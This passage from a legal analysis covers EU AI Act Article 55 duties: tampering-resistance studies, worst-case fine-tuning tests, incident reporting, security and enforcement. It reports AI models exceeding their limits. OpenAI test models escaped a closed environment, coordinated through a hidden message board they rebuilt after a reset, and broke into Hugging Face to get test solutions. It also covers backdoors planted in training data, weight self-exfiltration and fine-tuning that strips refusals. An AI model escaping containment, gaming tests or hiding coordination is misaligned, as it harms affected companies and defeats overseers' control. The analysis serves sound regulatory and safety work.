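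The provider would need these steps less if its safeguards survived attempts to remove them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness.

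Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The best of the extra defences lowered the worst score only from 0.88 to 0.76, and even before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on the general-knowledge test instead of 45%. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, but greater size did not seem to help. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples.

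Developers of such defences often report much better results. Casper and colleagues found that developers claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. TamperBench also shows how the choice of attack affects the result. One defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack, but no defence in that comparison kept the score below 0.82 under the full-strength attack. A provider that tests its own defence has a clear incentive to use only weak attacks.

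Hossain and colleagues tested defences that make a model refuse, not defences that keep it from learning something. *Deep Ignorance* describes the main experiment on the second kind. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A gentler filter, used in the last stage of training, passed flagged documents to a classifier that decided which ones to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

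The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid one of the best of those added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still a modest barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could usually run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think good training material may be the greater obstacle, because the collection of biology texts and test questions they drew on cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions about dangerous biology when given a passage that contained the answer. Another safeguard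 reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such passages. However, a person who can find the right passages may not need much help from the model.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It halved the biology text in several of gpt-oss's pre-training datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins". The two results are compatible, because a model can learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain. *Deep Ignorance* is the better-controlled experiment, since its models differed only in their data and safeguards, but those models were much weaker than gpt-oss. Nobody has yet shown that strict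 filtering works as well for a model near the frontier.

Filtering also works poorly against some risks. It seems to work best for specialised scientific knowledge and less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Hacking is hard to filter out too, as Moonshot's modest results with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest.

The evidence is therefore strongest for data filtering, which a provider has to do before pre-training. Alder's provider could filter the data and train again, but that would produce a new model, and the old weights would remain in circulation.

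### Testing the worst case

A provider can find out how dangerous an attacker could make its model by carrying out the attack itself. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, millions of dollars to spend on computing and the ability to collect specialised data, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly 0% with little effect on its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges with access to a command line.

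The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 overall. Hacking skill barely improved, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the company's "High" capability level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

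OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download, because it would have few meaningful ways to intervene after release. It found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available. However, it had not given the other models the same training, so it probably underestimated them. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone, since successive releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

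OpenAI measured gpt-oss against systems from 2025, and open-weight models have since become much more capable, so the results are of little use for judging today's models. The method is more useful, but Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

A provider can also run this test after release, because it still has the weights. If Alder remains acceptably safe after a serious attempt to make it dangerous, its provider can fully meet the duty to mitigate without controlling any copies. The Code's safety margin has to allow for later improvements in the model's capabilities, so a narrow pass would not be enough. The provider would also have to repeat the test as tools and training methods improved.

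### Keeping the decision open

The Code lists a period of hosted access before the weights are published as an example of a safety mitigation, and Z.ai used one for GLM-5.3. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and said the weights would follow on 4 November, which left 12 days to discover unexpected uses. That is shorter than the Code's usual evaluation period, although a provider can begin testing before the hosted launch.

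Researchers are also looking for ways to release only part of a model. In a split release, users run some of the model on their own machines and the provider keeps the rest. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A provider could also publish the weights in encrypted form and encrypt each user's input, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. For a frontier model, the practical choice is still to host the model for a period before publishing its weights, which is useful only if the provider is willing to cancel publication when the results are bad.

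### What does Article 55 require when the provider can't control the copies?

Suppose Alder's provider runs the worst-case test in July 2027 and finds that a retrained copy gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The provider withdraws the weights, warns the companies it knows are using Alder, and asks hosting sites to remove copies. Many people still have copies when the Article 55 duties begin to apply on 2 August.

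On one view, the provider complies because Article 55(1)(b) covers only what it can still do. The law should not require the impossible, and the European Commission wants measures to be "effective, adequate, and proportionate" to the risks. The Act also allows open-weight models with systemic risk, since it places extra duties on their providers instead of banning the models. The Code ends the commitment to secure a model once its weights are public. The provider could add that the danger comes from people who modify Alder, and that the Guidelines treat changes by other companies separately.

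The last argument is weak. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, far below the one-third threshold, so whoever does it would not normally become a provider. If Alder's provider were not responsible either, nobody would have to address the risk under Article 55. Under Measure 5.1 of the Code, the original provider is also expected to plan for hostile fine-tuning.

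On the other view, the provider failed by releasing the model. The case for reading a pre-release check into Article 55 is strongest here, because the provider knows it can't take the weights back. It should have assessed what others could do with the model and kept the weights private if the risk was unacceptable. Even thorough efforts after release would not repair that mistake. Samwald and colleagues support this view in a recital on the precautionary principle, which they consider particularly important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

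The choice between the two views should depend on the release date. Alder's provider published the weights in March 2025, when Article 55 did not yet apply to anyone, so the release cannot have breached it. From August 2027 the provider must do everything that is still effective and proportionate, but it can meet the duty only in part, because measures that do not affect the most dangerous users are hard to call effective. The same reasoning applies to a provider if the Commission designates its open-weight model as a systemic-risk model after release.

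By contrast, Article 55 has applied to Dogwood's provider since the day it released the model, 1 September 2026. If it published the weights that day without testing what a hostile user could do with them, the second view fits, because the duty applied when it chose to publish. A provider that tested the worst case carefully and found the risk acceptable would have complied, even if an unforeseen danger appeared later, so not every open-weight release above the threshold is unlawful.

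If Alder's provider published a much more capable version in July 2027, it would formally still have until the 2027 deadline to comply. But Article 111(3) requires providers to take the necessary steps to comply, and that is hard to reconcile with publishing weights the provider expects it won't be able to control or justify a month later.

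## Can incident reporting and cybersecurity protection start after release?

A provider can start reporting incidents and securing its model at any time after release. If it hosts the model, it can meet both duties in full from then on. But it may have lost the information it needs to explain earlier incidents, and new security measures cannot undo an earlier theft of the model's weights.

### What counts as a serious incident?

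The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. Under Article 3(49), it is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

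The European Commission applies this list to general-purpose models too, and adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. These include cyberattacks and the "exfiltration" of weights, in which an intruder, or the model itself, copies or moves the weights out of secure storage.

Theft of weights is not on the Act's own list, and it may harm nobody at first. The Commission includes it because theft can affect the provider's duties to mitigate risks and secure the model. A provider could challenge this addition in court, but the AI Office would want to know about a theft because the thief can run the model without any of the provider's filters.

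The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. If a criminal uses code written by Birch to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the provider has to report the death even though a person carried out the attack. A near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, doesn't need its own report, but a signatory of the Code may have to update its Model Report because of it.

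### Deadlines

Article 55(1)(c) requires reports "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines for signatories, with an allowance for exceptional circumstances.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
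| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting an incident runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. Suspecting that the model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm is enough, even without proof.

Suppose Birch's provider learns on 1 September 2026 that an agent running on Birch has broken into a logistics company's servers. The provider's first report is due by 6 September. It gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, and what the provider has done or recommends. The root-cause analysis can come later.

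The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, so the first update is due by 4 October. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has repaired the harm where possible and assessed and mitigated the related systemic risks. If it does this on 20 October, the final report is due within 60 days, by 19 December. The provider must keep records for five years from the incident or the date of the record, whichever is later, so it must keep a final report dated 19 December 2026 until December 2031.

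A provider that has never filed a report can use the Commission's reporting template, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. Neither the Commission nor the Code treats a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Information that may already be gone

In a recital on incident reporting, Samwald and colleagues warn that providers can't gather all the relevant information after an incident. By the time a provider hears of one, the records may be scattered, overwritten or lost.

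The root-cause analysis depends most on old records. It has to describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguard that failed. If Birch's provider deletes conversations after 30 days and learns in September about an attack from June, it can't reconstruct what the attacker asked. If it has also deleted the weights of the June version of the model, it can't rerun the attack either.

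Reporting is still possible despite such gaps, because signatories report to the best of their knowledge and state which information they do not yet have. A provider that starts late can therefore meet the duty for an old incident it has just discovered, but its report will be less useful. For future incidents, it should keep logs for as long as privacy law allows, save each version of the model that people use, and decide who can approve a report within two days.

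The Code also asks signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. The provider of an open-weight model will still miss some incidents, because it can't see private use. But Article 55(1)(c) covers "relevant information", and a provider that searches properly and reports what it finds can meet the duty in full without controlling copies of the model.

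### Must a provider report incidents from before the duty began?

Birch came under Article 55 on 20 April 2026. Suppose a criminal had used it to break into a bank in January, and the provider had learned of the attack that month. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines expressly settle whether the provider had to report it once Article 55 applied.

The wording favours late reporting, since Article 55(1)(c) sets no earliest date for incidents and the Code covers the model's entire lifecycle. Late reports are also useful, because an attack that worked in January may work again in May, perhaps on another company's model. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the parallel duty for high-risk systems, describes reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns.

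On the other hand, the Article 55 duties apply only from the moment of classification, so in January the provider had no duty to report anything. The Code's five-day deadline would have passed almost three months before the duty began, which suggests that the Code wasn't written with such cases in mind. EU courts also generally avoid applying new rules to events that were already over, though they apply them to the continuing effects of earlier events.

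That last distinction is a sensible way to decide. If the provider knew about the attack and had resolved it before 20 April, it should not have to file a separate report. If the attacker's method still worked on 20 April, the incident was unresolved and the provider should have reported it within five days of that date. If the provider discovered the January attack only in June, the Code's time limit would start then.

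The case for reporting is clearest when someone has stolen a model's weights, because the thief still has them. If someone stole a hosted model's weights in 2026 and its provider has until August 2027 to comply, the theft will still pose a risk at that deadline.

Even when an old incident needs no separate report, the Code requires signatories to use information about it when they identify and estimate systemic risks. A break-in from January therefore belongs in the risk assessment for Birch's first Model Report.

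### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to find the solutions to a hacking test. Küsters describes the events in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, based on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference. The models were taking the test in a closed environment, but they escaped and reached the internet. Many copies of the models had worked together, using an internal tool for distributing software as a message board to share ways to get out. OpenAI found the board and reset it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

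Hugging Face saw tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The OECD's incident database entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the intruders stole no customer data.

The timeline below combines The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* with The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The information about the Commission comes from an official's remarks to reporters on 31 July, quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

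| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees models reaching the open internet from the test environment. |
| June | An alert at OpenAI does not stop the test. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, which it has reported to law enforcement. It does not know whose agent was responsible. |
| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the Commission. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models did it. |
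| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report. |

The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI first suspected its own models after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, it informed the Commission in time. The sightings in May would not have started the five-day period if the models had only reached the internet. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' systems. If one of those intrusions was serious and OpenAI knew of it earlier, OpenAI should have reported it separately.

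OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Küsters adds that OpenAI's staff found the first sign they could act on in data about its computer systems, not in the models' written reasoning, although some models had apparently recognised in that reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. A provider setting up incident tracking for the first time should therefore record network traffic and server access as well as conversations.

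### Does the duty cover a model under test?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover research, testing or development of a model before its release. Küsters concludes that the incident probably fell outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

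At least two models took part in the Hugging Face break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* describes as a released product available in Europe whose provider must report serious incidents. The other was a more capable, unreleased model. The Next Web notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover this second model, although it carried out most of the break-in.

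There is a good argument for a duty to report in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 2(8) excludes only activity before release, and the Commission treats a provider's later work on a released model as part of the same lifecycle. However, the order of events matters, because if the break-in came before the launch, GPT-5.6 Sol was also still a model under test. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, the same month as the break-in.

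Whether the exclusion covered the unreleased model may depend on how OpenAI trained it. If it came from the same large pre-training run as a model already on the EU market, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and the exclusion would no longer apply. If it came from a new run, the exclusion probably did apply. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to tests that a company deliberately carries out outside the laboratory. It probably does not describe the agents' escape, even though they acted on a real company's servers.

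This leaves a gap, because companies run many of their most dangerous tests before release. Küsters points out that independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones, and asks the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts have also questioned whether the Act covers such incidents, which the Commission is now looking into.

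The exclusion is little help to a provider whose model is already on the market. If Birch escapes from a test environment in November 2026 and breaks into another company's systems, the provider can't argue that the test came before release.

### How severe must an incident be?

The threshold is also unclear, as two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents show. In May 2026, thousands of agents allegedly took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. That same month, according to independent security researchers, agents targeted RubyGems, a public collection of software, and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw.

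OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face break-in but neither of these, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson mentioned an incident report from OpenAI when discussing the German website, but the spokesperson may have meant the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

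If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, there was no serious incident, and even a failed attempt to exploit the flaw might be only a near miss. The website case is harder to dismiss because taking control of someone else's site is a cybersecurity breach. The dispute there would be over whether the breach was "serious". Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. A provider that starts complying late has good reason to interpret it more broadly, because a brief report takes little effort and the AI Office does not yet know the provider's record.

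### Security that can start on any day

To meet the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d), a signatory of the Code first sets a Security Goal (Measure 6.1), which specifies the attackers its protections must stop. These must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The Code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. They have their own hacking tools but no existing access to the company.

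Insiders include employees, spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights. The provider also has to consider any other attackers it expects. For a very capable model, these may include foreign states with far larger budgets.

Measure 6.2 then requires protections that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4.

| Area | Main protections | What the provider may be unable to supply late |
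|---|---|---|
| General security | Several proofs of identity at login, prompt software updates, filters for fraudulent email | Nothing |
| Stored weights | A register of every copy, strong encryption, alerts when someone copies weights to an unapproved device, restricted access to data centres | A complete list of copies made earlier |
| Access to weights in use | Approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months, and limits on how fast data can leave | Nothing |
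| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, closed environments for models, checks of training data for tampering | Checks on data that no longer exist |
| Assurance | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for finding flaws, constant monitoring and a response team | Nothing |

A signatory may use different protections if they achieve the same objectives, and may introduce them in stages as its model becomes more capable. Birch's provider can't use the allowance for stages to delay, because Birch already had high-impact capabilities on the day the duty began.

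The provider should first look for copies of the model's weights. If researchers once copied Birch's weights to a rented server and forgot about them, encrypting the official copy won't protect the one on the server. Once the provider has found and secured or deleted every copy, it can meet the cybersecurity duty in full, even if its earlier security was careless.

### What new security can't repair

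If someone stole Birch's weights in February 2026, improving security in April would protect only the copies the provider still had. The provider could cancel stolen passwords, investigate, report the theft and warn others, but the thief could keep the model and modify it so that it no longer refuses requests. For that copy, the provider is in much the same position as one that has published its weights. It can meet the security duty only in part, and it has to take the stolen copy into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

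The provider may not know about a theft. Without access logs from February, an investigator can find traces of an intruder only by luck. If the investigator finds none, the provider should tell the AI Office that it has found no sign of theft and explain how little it could check, instead of reporting that no theft took place.

An attacker might also tamper with the model during training, by adding texts to the training data that teach it to write insecure code when it reads a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. This behaviour would be in the weights, so new protections on the servers would not remove it. If the provider still has the data, it can search for the planted texts. Otherwise it has to test the model for hidden behaviour without knowing the phrase. As with other harmful training data, removing the behaviour may mean returning to a saved earlier version or training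 a new model.

Someone could also have altered the weights after training. The provider can detect this by comparing the weights with a trusted older copy, or by comparing their digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file, which changes if any part of the file does) with one taken earlier. A provider that has no earlier fingerprint can take one now, but can use it only to detect changes made after that.

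### When does the security commitment end?

The Code's security commitment is meant to prevent unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. It lasts until the weights are publicly available for download or the provider has securely deleted them. Once anyone can download Alder's weights, the commitment no longer applies to them, because they no longer need protection from theft.

Deletion ends the commitment for a similar reason, but a provider may later need old versions to investigate an incident or repeat an evaluation. If Birch's provider keeps the October 2025 version for this purpose, it has to protect that version too.

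Article 55(1)(d) itself contains neither end point, and publication does not remove every security risk. An attacker who breaks into Alder's official download page could replace the model file with one that has hidden behaviour, and thousands of companies might install it. Alder's provider should therefore still protect the page and publish a fingerprint of the original file so that users can check their copies. The provider can take both steps at any time, at little expense.

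The commitment also seems to end if a thief posts the weights online, because the Code does not specify who must have made them public. The provider would still have to report the theft and mitigate the resulting risks, and could still be in breach for failing to prevent it.

A model is also exempt from the commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A criminal would gain little by stealing such a model. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, the October 2025 version of Birch is probably exempt by now. Later versions could also become exempt if the provider stops improving them.

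The Code does not explain how to compare two models when each is better at different tasks. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a hosted model could be worse than Kimi at most tasks and still better at breaking into computers. An attacker who stole the hosted model would then gain hacking ability that Kimi does not offer. A cautious provider would claim the exemption only if the public model is at least as capable in every area that matters for systemic risk. A company that has not signed the Code can't rely on the exemption directly, but it can argue that less protection is "adequate" for a model that would be of little value to a thief.

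### How well do AI companies protect their weights?

There appears to be no public measurement of how well the leading companies protect their weights, so outsiders have to judge from incidents. In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in TanStack, a widely used collection of free software. According to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident*, the attack affected two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attacker took a limited number of credentials, such as passwords or access keys, from some of the company's internal code repositories. An attacker can therefore get inside a leading AI company through software its staff trust, and stolen credentials can help an intruder get further, but the incident does not show that weights were at risk.

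The summer's escapes are more worrying for the part of Appendix 4 that deals with models as insiders. Its main protection against a model that tries to copy its own weights is a closed environment, and OpenAI's models got out of one. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Neither company's models are known to have copied their own weights, and a test environment may have weaker barriers than the servers that store weights. But a provider that relies on a closed environment now needs evidence that its own model can't get out.

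The AI Office is better placed than the public to judge. Constantin reports that the Office asked providers in its first formal requests whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. The Office also has the security information in signatories' Model Reports. A provider that commissions an outside security review soon after the duty begins will learn which protections are missing, and can give the Office evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's own assurances.

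## What can the Commission do when a duty can no longer be met?

The European Commission can fine a provider only for a duty that already applied when the provider failed to meet it, and only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can restrict or withdraw a model without proving intent or negligence. A provider that could not have complied may therefore avoid a fine but still have to take its model off the market.

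### The powers in force since August 2026

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documentation written under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts | The provider's information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks |
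| 93 | Request measures, up to withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that has lost its training logs should therefore say so, since disclosing the loss is not misleading. The Commission could fine a provider that presented a figure reconstructed in 2026 as a record from 2024.

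*Article 92* of the AI Act requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the AI Office request the same access as the provider's own employees have, including to the weights, source code and servers. The AI Office can also have the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. These powers can't recover a version the provider has deleted. The Commission would struggle to show negligence if the provider deleted the version years before anyone asked for it, but would have a much easier case if the provider deleted it after receiving the request.

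The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €60 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets no lower maximum for small companies.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow each day until a company complies. They would be the obvious way to make a provider perform a late duty, but the article mentions them only in its rules for setting the amount. It never expressly lets the Commission impose them, so a provider would have good grounds to contest one.

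### The gap in Article 93

Article 93(1) lists three kinds of measure the Commission may request. Point (a) covers "appropriate measures to comply with the obligations set out in Articles 53 and 54", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, but does not mention Article 55. Point (b) covers measures to mitigate risk, but only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. Point (c) covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and sets no further condition.

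The Commission can therefore request that Birch's provider complete its technical documentation, but it can't use point (a) to request that the provider start tracking incidents or secure its servers. Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, suggests that the legislators wanted a broader power, because it states that compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through such requests, without limiting this to two articles. But a recital can't add to the articles listed in point (a), and the EU didn't change that list when it amended the Act in July 2026.

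Providers' duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3) does not seem to close the gap. Point (a) covers Article 53, but if the duty to cooperate let the Commission request anything, the conditions in point (b) would serve no purpose.

The gap matters less than it first appears, because Article 55 binds providers directly and the Commission can fine them for breaching it. It also has indirect routes:

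- If the provider has not reported an incident, the Commission can request the information under Article 91.
- If the provider's security is poor, the Commission can evaluate the model and then request better security as a way to mitigate risk.
- If the provider has not evaluated its model, the Commission can do so itself.

When a duty can no longer be met, the Commission cannot act as quickly and loses one ground for a fine. Ignoring a request under Article 93 is a separate infringement, so a provider that ignores a request about its documentation can be fined both for ignoring it and for the missing documents. But a provider with no incident tracking can be fined only for breaching Article 55.

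Oddly, the wording also requires the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting a filter under point (b), but not before requesting withdrawal under point (c). The principle of proportionality partly corrects this, because it requires an authority to choose the least burdensome measure that works. A provider facing withdrawal could argue that the Commission should first have evaluated the model and considered a filter.

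The AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. Alder's provider can't retrieve the weights it published, but it could commit to hosting each new version for two months before publishing that version's weights. Such commitments cover only systemic risks, so they can't settle a dispute about lost copyright records.

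Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. An authority must give exact reasons for a measure and, except in urgent cases, allow the provider at least ten working days to respond before taking it.

### Proceedings and time limits

The Commission's procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before opening proceedings for a fine. If it pursues a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

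In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings. There must be initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can then prevent the provider from offering the model. This power covers any infringement of the Act, including a breach of Article 55. Its legal basis could be challenged, however. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for these proceedings, which is weak support for a power to keep a model off the market. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, includes the power to order interim measures in the law itself.

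The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing infringement, the five years begin when the infringement ends. Suppose Birch's provider, which should have notified the Commission by 4 May 2026, does so on 1 December 2026. The Commission then has until about 1 December 2031. If it requests information on 1 March 2030 about the delay, a new five-year period begins and runs until March 2035. Further requests could extend the deadline again, but only until December 2036, ten years after the infringement ended. Time during which the case is before the Court doesn't count.

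A provider that comes forward late thus gains something concrete, because until it does so the five years may not even start.

### The chance passed before the duty began

Alder's provider chose its training data in 2024 and published the weights in March 2025, before Chapter V of the AI Act applied. The Commission can't fine the provider for either decision, because Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing people for acts that were not offences when they committed them.

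The Court of Justice applied this principle in *Kirk* (63/83, 1984). British authorities had prosecuted a Danish captain for fishing in British coastal waters on 6 January 1983. On 25 January, the Council adopted a regulation, backdated to 1 January, that allowed Britain to exclude foreign boats. The Court held that the backdating could not make the captain's fishing on 6 January punishable. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), a case about a cartel of pipe makers, the Court confirmed that the principle also covers fines the Commission imposes on companies.

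From August 2027 the Commission can judge what Alder's provider does about the consequences. If the provider could write most of the documentation but writes none, that is a new infringement, which the Commission could easily call negligent. A provider that does everything still possible by the deadline has not performed late.

A harder case is a provider that destroys its own ability to comply before a duty takes effect. Suppose Alder's provider deletes its training logs in January 2027 to save storage costs, before the documentation duty binds it in August. The Commission could still reasonably treat the resulting gap as negligent, because the provider knew it would need the logs. The EU published the Act in July 2024, and Article 111(3) requires providers of older models to take the steps necessary to comply. The Commission could hardly say the same about logs deleted in 2023, before the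 EU had adopted the Act.

Birch's provider is in a similar position under Article 55, which did not bind it until April 2026. The Commission can fine it only for unreasonable delay after that.

### The provider missed a duty that applied

When Birch's provider missed the notification deadline in May 2026, it infringed Article 52. To fine it, the Commission still has to prove intent or negligence. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), a case about fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the law. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), a competition case, the Court held that a company can't escape a fine because its lawyers had told it the conduct was legal.

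By these standards, a provider that stopped counting its compute after release was probably negligent, while one that counted carefully and reached a total slightly below the threshold probably was not. A provider can also disagree with the Guidelines in good faith, but *Schenker* suggests that its own legal opinion won't protect it if the Court later agrees with the Commission.

It is less clear whether the Commission can fine providers for infringements during the first year, when the duties applied but Article 101 did not. The Commission promised that, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories of the Code that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith, and that it would enforce all duties in full from then on. The Charter also forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the company acted, and there was no fine until August 2026. Providers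 had known since 2024 that fines were coming, but they had also known the date on which fines would start. The better view is therefore that the Commission can't fine a provider for an infringement that ended before 2 August 2026. If the infringement continued after that date, as with Birch's missing notification, the Commission should count only the later part towards its duration.

A provider that performs a duty late has still committed an infringement, but its late performance affects the size of the fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement and to keep the fine proportionate. In *Man (Sugar)* (181/84, 1985), a British trader had paid a deposit to guarantee that it would export sugar. It applied for the export licences about four hours late, and the authorities kept the whole deposit of £1,670,370. The Court held that this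 was disproportionate because the deadline for the paperwork was secondary to the duty to export. Notification under the AI Act is similarly secondary to the duty to control risks, so a provider that notified a month late but had assessed its model on time should expect a much smaller fine than one that did neither.

Some steps that were due before release can't be made up afterward. Suppose Dogwood's provider published its weights on 1 September 2026 without testing what a hostile user could do with them. If it runs the test in January, it can use good results to show that the infringement caused little danger, but bad results may increase the fine by revealing how grave the infringement was. The provider should still test, because the duty to assess risks continues and deliberately avoiding the results would look much worse than negligence.

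### The duty applies now but is impossible

EU law accepts that nobody has to do the impossible, but the courts interpret this principle narrowly. The leading example is *Scuola Elementare Maria Montessori v Commission* (C-622/16 P, 2018). Italy had exempted some church and other non-commercial property from a tax, and the Commission found that this was unlawful state aid. Normally Italy would have had to recover the money, but the Commission did not order recovery because Italy's land and tax databases didn't show which owners had benefited and by how much.

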